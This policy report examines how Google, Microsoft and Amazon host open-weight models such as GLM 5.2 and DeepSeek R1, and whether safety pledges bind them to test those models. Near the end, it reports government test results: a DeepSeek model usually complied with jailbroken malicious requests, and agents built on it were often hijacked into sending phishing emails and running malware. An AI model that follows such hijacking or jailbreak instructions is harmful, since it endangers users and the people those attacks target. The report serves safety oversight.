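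Google relies on Hugging Face and an outside company to scan Hugging Face models for malware, passwords or keys left in the files, and file types that can run hidden code. Model Garden blocks any model that Hugging Face flags as unsafe. If a model is only suspicious, Google marks it but still lets customers deploy it, and advises them to review it thoroughly first.

None of these checks measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Microsoft at least says it evaluates the safety of the models it sells directly, but Google makes no such claim in its guide to Model Garden.

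Google's launch notices don't fill this gap. When it added GLM 5.2 in August, Google Cloud said the model was suited to coding and long tasks and stated how much text it could handle. The October notice for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was similar. A month later, Google offered an updated version that it said was better at reasoning and coding. If the Seoul commitments apply to hosts, improvements like these could call for a new risk assessment, but Google announced only the better performance.

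Google restricts access to some of its own models. Customers need approval under its Fairwind Program to use the versions of Gemini 4 meant for defensive cybersecurity. They also need approval to use AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Google could require similar approval for GLM 5.2, but the launch notice sets no such condition. Instead, Google lets customers' administrators allow only the models they have vetted.

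### Whether abuse monitoring covers open models

Google's ordinary abuse monitoring begins with classifiers that look for suspicious activity. If they find something that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. Google can then ask the customer for an explanation. It may suspend customers who don't fix the problem or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

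This process probably doesn't cover open-weight models from other developers. Google Cloud describes it in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a heading that refers only to Google's own models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes the logging as "for Google models". In its overview of security controls, Google Cloud says prompt logging is off by default for managed partner and open models. A year earlier, Google Cloud had expressly limited abuse monitoring to Google's large language models.

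Google says the process covers its "Generative AI Services", which could include a managed Llama endpoint. The classifiers might also check requests without storing them, so the default for logging doesn't rule out automated checks. AWS says it may run its classifiers on other developers' models, but Google doesn't say this about open models.

Extending the process to open models would also leave gaps. By default, Google doesn't log prompts for this purpose, even those sent to Gemini, if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that replaces the standard online terms.

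In November, Google began letting companies attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their requests. If one person misuses a bank's assistant, Google can trace the violation to that person's identifier and may not need to act against the bank's whole project. Google announced the feature for Gemini and for Veo, its video generator, but not for open models.

### The stricter rules for some closed models

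Google monitors the use of certain closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more closely. Before using one, a customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which amends the customer's contract. Google then stores all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer use automated tools to look for abuse. The addendum covers all versions of Claude Mythos and Fable, as well as OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It excludes every other OpenAI model on the platform, including the open-weight gpt-oss.

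These rules show that Google can monitor a model it didn't train, but they don't cover every closed-weight model. xAI's Grok 4.7 isn't on the list, and recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models are covered only when customers use them through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The list seems to depend more on capability and access to cyber features than on whether a model's weights are closed.

That could explain why GLM 5.2 isn't covered. AISI found it about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, and the rules for Opus start at version 4.7. But the list gives no capability threshold, so nobody can tell from it how powerful an open-weight model would have to be before Google applied the same rules.

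Developers also have some say in how Google handles customer data. Customers who want Google to store nothing need the developer's approval, and Anthropic requires them to let Google share their Fable 5 data with the company. As on Bedrock, the developer of an open-weight model has little power to set such conditions, but the host could impose them itself.

### Model Armor

Model Armor is a separate Google service that filters the requests sent to a model and the answers it returns. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes it as a way to block malicious input, protect sensitive data and enforce a company's own safety rules, including for applications on other clouds.

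In *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, lists filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, jailbreaks, malicious links, and sensitive data such as credit card numbers. A filter for child sexual abuse material is always on for anyone who uses the service. Customers set the confidence level that triggers the other filters and choose whether the service only reports problems or also blocks them. The dangerous content filter seems the most likely to catch a request for help with a weapon, but Promptfoo doesn't explain what that filter covers.

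Customers must switch Model Armor on, and using it with an open model takes more work than using it with Gemini. According to Google Cloud, the platform's built-in integration screens only Gemini's requests and answers. For other models, customers can call Model Armor from their own software. This works with any model on any cloud, according to Google Cloud's 2025 documentation, but Model Armor acts only as a detector, so the customer's software has to do the blocking. Customers can also screen traffic at the network level, for example on the load balancers that distribute requests among machines.

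Google charges customers its standard rates for Model Armor, even when they use it with a gateway product that is free during its preview.

Model Armor has the same weakness as Guardrails on Bedrock, because a customer who wants to misuse GLM 5.2 can leave it off. Google's general guide to managed open models doesn't mention a built-in filter. A model may have its own safety settings, so customers should check its model card, the catalogue entry that describes it.

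Google also sells a policy engine that checks each action an agent proposes against the user's request and against rules the customer writes in ordinary English, such as a limit on payments. In October, Google extended the engine beyond Gemini to other developers' models, including Llama models on Google's own endpoints and models that customers run with vLLM. The engine can stop a harmful action that a text filter might miss, but it doesn't support answers streamed as the model writes them. It also offers little protection against a malicious customer, because the customer writes the rules.

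For models that other developers trained, Google's documentation supports these entries:

| Safeguard | Managed open models | Customer-run models |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of model files | Asserted for featured partners | Documented for Hugging Face models, by Hugging Face and its scanning company |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not stated | Not stated |
| Automated checks for misuse | Unclear, probably only for Google's own models | Not stated |
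| Prompt logging to detect abuse | Documented: off by default | Not stated |
| Model Armor | Documented: optional | Documented: optional |

### Google's policies and the developer's terms

In October 2024, Google Cloud added a section on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to its terms. Google cites this section as its basis for checking whether customers have broken its Acceptable Use Policy or its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. According to ConductAtlas, the Prohibited Use Policy bans deceiving others and facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery, among other things. If Google suspended a customer from Google Cloud altogether, the customer would lose access to both managed endpoints and its own copies of open-weight models there.

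The developer's licence is separate from Google's policies, so a customer could obey those policies and still break Meta's licence for Llama, or do the reverse. Anthropic's commercial terms apply to customers who use Claude on Vertex AI, and Google uses its abuse monitoring to make sure they comply. Google doesn't describe a similar arrangement for Meta's licence or those of the Chinese developers.

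Google Cloud says its platform's certifications still apply when customers use a managed open model, but it refers them to the model card or the developer for details about the model itself. This distinction between service and model fits the argument that a managed endpoint is the host's "system" under the Seoul commitments even if the model isn't the host's. It also means that a customer who wants to know about GLM 5.2's dangerous capabilities may have to ask Zhipu rather than Google.

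Google launched GLM 5.2 and both versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Vertex AI as public previews. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may normally use previews only for evaluation and testing, and may not show the output to outsiders. Google exempts a list of products and can permit other uses in writing. A company that wants to put GLM 5.2 in a public assistant would therefore need to check that its use is allowed. The restriction could limit how many people a preview reaches, but it doesn't test whether the model is safe.

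### Gemma, Google's own open-weight model

Google trained Gemma, so even on the narrow reading Google's pledges can cover the model if it is powerful enough. Google Cloud (2026) introduced Gemma 4 26B as a managed model in April 2026. Customers can also run it themselves, as Google Cloud's *Google models* explains.

Gemma 3 27B, an earlier model about the same size as Gemma 4 26B, scored above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The newer model probably would too, so the White House commitments would cover it if their threshold is fixed at July 2023. It is much less likely to match the most advanced models of 2026, which it would have to do for the Seoul text to cover it. If the White House commitments apply, Google has to red-team Gemma 4 and report on it publicly, but it would have to do the same for GLM 5.2 only on the broad reading.

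For documentation on both Gemma and GLM 5.2, Google tells customers to read the model card or contact the developer. Google developed Gemma, has its training records, and can answer questions about its own tests. For GLM 5.2, Google would have to rely on what Zhipu provides or test the model itself.

It is less clear how Google's monitoring rules apply to Gemma. Gemma is a Google model, so the ordinary abuse monitoring should cover its managed endpoint. But Google also lists it among its managed open models, for which prompt logging is off by default. If that default applies, Google logs no more of customers' use of Gemma than of their use of DeepSeek's models.

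## DeepSeek-R1 on the three clouds, checked clause by clause

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all later sold it as a managed endpoint on their clouds. DeepSeek had signed neither pledge, so the pledges could cover R1 there only through the signature of the company hosting it.

### How R1 reached each cloud

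Microsoft added R1 to Azure on 29 January, nine days after the model's release (China Daily, 2025). It ran R1 as a managed endpoint with a content filter on by default, though customers could opt out. Microsoft's launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, claimed "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of the model's behaviour and security reviews. The post gave no results and didn't name the dangers Microsoft had tested for. Foley's (2025) *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* reports that Microsoft officials also spoke of "automated red teaming". Automated tests can run within nine days, but a study of biological risks with outside experts would normally take longer.

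Amazon followed on 30 January, mostly with versions that customers ran themselves. BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* (2025) reprints the announcement, which describes four ways to run the models. Customers could launch the full model through SageMaker JumpStart or Bedrock Marketplace, choosing the machines and paying by the hour. They could also run R1's "distilled" versions, smaller models trained to imitate it, by importing them into Bedrock or installing them on rented machines.

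AWS "highly" recommended its Guardrails filter but didn't switch it on. On Bedrock Marketplace, the customer's software had to send each request and answer to the filter separately. AWS reported no safety tests of its own.

AWS launched its managed R1 endpoint on Bedrock on 10 March, as Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer DeepSeek R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model* (2025) confirms. AWS claimed to be the first cloud to offer R1 as a "fully managed, generally available model". That claim must depend on the words "generally available", because Azure had already been running a managed endpoint for almost six weeks.

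AWS again left the filter and the testing to customers in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. It offered them automatic tests for accuracy, robustness and toxicity, none of which measures whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Customers had to request access to the model, but AWS described no check on who they were.

Google's managed endpoint came last. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek R1 (0528)* dates it to 8 July 2025 and identifies the model as R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Customers could already run R1 themselves from Model Garden, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Optimizing LLMs serving with the new NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM container on Vertex AI* contains a timestamp from 26 June.

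Nardini and Bhagwat (2025) announced the managed version on Google's blog in *Build with more flexibility*. They explained that a customer would otherwise need eight advanced H200 chips to run R1. Hosting therefore widens access to a model whose weights are already public. They also said that the endpoint had no outbound internet access, which protects customers' data. They mentioned neither safety tests nor a content filter.

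### Brad Smith's testimony

On 8 May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the US Senate's commerce committee. Senator Jacky Rosen asked him about Chinese models that might spread an ideology or collect Americans' data (Tiber Creek Group, 2025). Smith said Microsoft didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's own app because of concerns about data security and propaganda. He said the model was different because Microsoft could analyse it and change it "to remove the harmful side effects" (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation).

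Smith spoke of changing the model's "code", but developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters its parameters. He didn't say what the harmful side effects were. Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025) also noted the lack of detail. Since he was answering a question about propaganda and data, his remark is weak evidence that Microsoft had reduced R1's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks.

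At the same hearing, Smith described much closer control over Microsoft's Copilot products, most of which start with OpenAI's models. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*, a model first goes to Microsoft's joint safety board with OpenAI. A second board at Microsoft then reviews the application, and red teams attack it before release. In his quoted remarks about DeepSeek, Smith mentions no such board.

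### What Microsoft changed in MAI-DS-R1

Smith was probably thinking of MAI-DS-R1, an altered version of R1 that Microsoft had released in April. That version has its own entry in Azure's catalogue, so his testimony doesn't show that Microsoft changed the R1 it had been selling since January.

Microsoft trained the altered version on about 460,000 examples. About 110,000 were safety examples from a public dataset, and Microsoft wrote the other 350,000 or so, in several languages, on topics where people had reported bias. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for these examples. One aim was to make the model answer questions that R1 avoided because of Chinese political restrictions. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the share of such prompts it answered rose from 30.7 to 99.3 per cent in a test of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages.

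The other aim was to reduce harmful answers. Microsoft tested R1, MAI-DS-R1 and R1-1776, a version of R1 altered by the AI search company Perplexity, on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer. Microsoft published only the rates, but only one set of group sizes adding up to 320 fits them.

| Type of request | Requests | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
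|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Copyright | 80 | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| All, including other types | 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

The overall rate of harmful answers fell by more than half, but 39 of the 74 that Microsoft eliminated were responses to copyright requests. Harmful answers to chemical and biological requests fell from 15 to 6. Those to cybercrime requests fell only from 27 to 20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

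R1 also shows its reasoning, and in half of the chemical and biological cases the reasoning was harmful. Microsoft's training cut that share to about 17 per cent. A host that filtered only the final answer would miss the harmful reasoning.

These rates measure how often a model complies with a request, not how much its answer would help someone build a weapon. Microsoft warned that the altered model could still produce unsafe content and that earlier "security considerations" remained. Microsoft advised developers to add filtering and monitoring.

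### Whether the retraining reached Microsoft's threshold

Microsoft's current safety framework requires it to screen a third-party model if fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, that is about 4.9 trillion tokens. Each of the 460,000 examples would have to contain more than 10 million tokens to reach the threshold in one pass, but the model can handle only 128,000 at a time. Even if every example had been that long, one pass would have taken:

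460,000 × 128,000 ≈ 5.9 × 10^10 tokens

5.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations

This is about 1.2 per cent of the threshold. Generating the examples with R1 would add roughly a third to the total. Microsoft would have needed more than 80 passes over the data to exceed the threshold, so MAI-DS-R1 almost certainly stayed far below it.

The first version of Microsoft's framework, in force in April 2025, covered models that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. Microsoft said it aimed to preserve R1's reasoning, which suggests it didn't expect a large gain in ability. Most of the model's scores barely changed, although its score on one coding test rose from 26 to 54 per cent.

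MAI-DS-R1 thus shows in practice how much a model's answers can change without the rule applying.

### Which duties applied to R1

Under the narrow reading, a pledge covers only models the signatory trained, so none of the model-specific duties applied to R1 on any of the three clouds. Under the broad reading, running a model for customers counts as deploying it, so the duties could apply to the managed endpoints from 29 January for Microsoft, 10 March for Amazon and 8 July for Google. Before those dates, Amazon's and Google's customers ran their own copies, which even the broad reading hardly covers.

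To be covered, R1 also had to be powerful enough. It was well above GPT-4, so it passed the White House test if the threshold stays fixed at July 2023, but not if the threshold moves. It was borderline on the Seoul test, at 3 points behind OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index at its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 47 Reasoning Models* called it a "frontier reasoning model".

The hosts' staff used similar words. An AWS vice-president praised R1's "frontier reasoning performance" in a statement from Amazon. In *Introducing DeepSeek R1 Model-as-a-service on Vertex AI Model Garden*, Bhagwat promised customers "frontier AI capabilities". A company that sells a model as frontier can't easily argue that the model was obviously too weak for the pledge to cover, even though advertising isn't a capability test.

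Google has the best argument on capability because it launched its endpoint so late. By then, its own Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 5 points higher than the original R1, although Google was offering the newer version of R1.

The table assumes that R1 was powerful enough.

| Duty | Narrow reading | Broad reading, managed endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for biological and cyber risks | Did not apply | Applied under Seoul. Under the White House text, only if adding a model to a cloud is a "release" |
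| Public report | Did not apply | As for red-teaming |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Did not apply | Applied under Seoul only |
| Not deploying if the risk stays too high | Did not apply | Applied under Seoul only |
| Channel for reporting flaws | Did not apply | Applied under both |

Under Seoul, the duties on thresholds and deployment are firmer than the other three, which the UK government text lists only as best practices.

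MAI-DS-R1 is an exception to the narrow column. Microsoft (2025) names itself as the developer in a summary of the model's training data, and it also published the new weights, so MAI-DS-R1 is Microsoft's own model in a way that R1 is not. If the White House threshold is fixed at July 2023, Microsoft owed red-teaming and a public report for MAI-DS-R1 even on the narrow reading.

### What each host did

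The next table compares each duty with the public record, whether or not the duty applied. "Not disclosed" means the company may have done the work privately. "Not met" means that the company had to publish something and its announcements lack it, or that its own rules exclude R1.

| Duty | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for biological and cyber risks | Partly met | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
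| Public report | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Thresholds for severe risk, applied to R1 | Not disclosed | Not met | Not disclosed |
| Decision whether to withhold R1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Channel for reporting flaws | Partly met | Partly met | Not disclosed |

Microsoft gets "partly met" for red-teaming because it said it had red-teamed R1 and later published the model's results on chemical, biological and cybercrime requests alongside those of MAI-DS-R1. But those requests tested the model's willingness to help. In its framework, Microsoft describes a much more demanding assessment for its own frontier models, in which testers may fine-tune a model or connect it to other tools to bring out its full abilities. Microsoft hasn't shown that it assessed R1 this way.

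The same results count towards a public report, but a customer looking at R1 would have had to find them in another model's entry. AWS and Google described R1's strengths and how to use it, and AWS also told customers to check the output for bias. Neither company's launch announcements included safety test results.

All three companies have published thresholds for severe risk. Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025, after R1 was on Azure, so it had no public threshold to apply at launch. It could have compared R1 with its thresholds afterwards, since its framework now calls for rescreening covered models at least every six months. Amazon's thresholds apply only to models that Amazon developed, which rules out R1. Google hasn't said whether it compared R1-0528 with its thresholds.

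Offering R1 didn't in itself break the promise to withhold dangerous models, because that promise applies only if safeguards can't keep the risk below a company's thresholds. Determining whether they can requires an assessment, and none of the hosts has published one for R1. The hosts also haven't said who approved the launch or what assessment result would have stopped it.

Microsoft says in its framework that employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns about a model's performance or possible vulnerabilities. It wrote this mainly about its own models, so the entry is marked only "partly met". AWS invited feedback on R1 through its forum and support staff, and in 2023 Amazon had promised to pass on reports of abuse that affected other companies' products. Neither company announced a reward for finding flaws in R1.

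### What independent tests measured

The most detailed official evaluation came from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared R1, R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

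NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 is unlikely to have done better.

CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking mainly endangers the customer who builds the agent, whereas the jailbreak result concerns customers or end users who intend harm themselves.

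V3.1 was the most capable of the three DeepSeek models, but the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. R1 was therefore not the most powerful tool for misuse, though it was easy to misuse.

The government had a political interest in the comparison. CAISI did the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, but small choices of method can't explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent.

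A more serious limit for judging the hosts is that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using a company's online service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. The results therefore cover only the model itself, without Azure's filter, AWS's abuse detection or anything Google may have added.

They are still a fair guide to how a copy behaves when a customer runs it without a filter, and probably to how R1 behaves on Bedrock when the customer hasn't added Guardrails. AWS might later notice the misuse and suspend the customer, but the model would already have answered the requests. On Azure, the default filter would have blocked some of the requests. It is hard to guess how many, because the filter has no category for biological, chemical or cyber misuse. To measure a host's contribution, testers would have to send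 the same requests to the cloud's endpoint with its filter on and off.

CAISI didn't test MAI-DS-R1, so its results don't show whether Microsoft's extra training would withstand a jailbreak. Microsoft's test of 320 requests doesn't show this either. R1 gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of those requests, less than half the rate CAISI found for R1-0528, but the two tests used different requests and CAISI was trying to get around the model's refusals.

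American senators raised the issue with Lutnick on 1 August, two months before CAISI published. They wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2025) that it was "probable" that R1 hadn't undergone comprehensive red-teaming before its release, and cited a Wall Street Journal reporter who had obtained instructions for a biological attack from it. One reporter's experience can't show how often R1 gives such instructions. But if the senators were right about DeepSeek's testing, the hosts could rely on little from the developer and had more reason to test R1 themselves.

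### The models that replaced R1

DeepSeek has since released V3.1, V3.2, V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash. Google planned to close its managed R1 endpoint in October 2026, which would leave V4.1-Flash as its only managed DeepSeek model. Azure has moved to newer versions such as V3.1 and V4 Pro. Bedrock still listed R1 in November, along with V3.1 and V3.2.

Google's staff didn't mention a safety review when discussing R1's successors in Google Cloud's forum thread *NEW Model API on Vertex AI*. When a customer asked for an experimental version of V3.2, the staff replied that they didn't plan to offer it as a managed service yet because it was experimental. They later said they were watching demand for the finished version.

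V4 Pro is more capable than R1 but further behind its rivals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Digital Today reported that CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. At the pace Epoch measured for the leading models, eight months of progress is about 9 points, three times R1's gap at its release. A host would therefore find it easier to exclude V4 Pro than R1 from the Seoul commitments, even though V4 Pro could help an attacker more.

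### Two models whose developers signed

Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and released Llama 3.1 405B two months later. The model was within a point of the leader on Epoch's index, so Meta's promise to assess severe risks before deployment very probably covered it. A customer who used it on Azure or Bedrock could hold its developer to that promise, which no customer could do with R1. The promise didn't oblige Microsoft or Amazon to test the copies they hosted.

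It also didn't give customers a published standard at the time. The deadline for safety frameworks was February 2025, seven months after the model's release. Meta published one, according to METR's list, but the list is undated and doesn't establish that the framework is still in force in late 2026. A customer should ask Meta for the current version and ask whether it applies to older models.

Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, also signed in Seoul, but METR's list showed no safety framework from it. Unless Zhipu has published one since, it has no framework in force, and customers have its signed promise but no thresholds or procedures to check the model against.

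Whether a developer has signed a safety pledge is also a poor guide to what the host has done to make the model safe. Microsoft said it had tested R1 and added a filter, although DeepSeek had signed no pledge. GLM-5.2's developer had signed one, but Azure customers get the model through Fireworks, whose models Microsoft says it hasn't evaluated.
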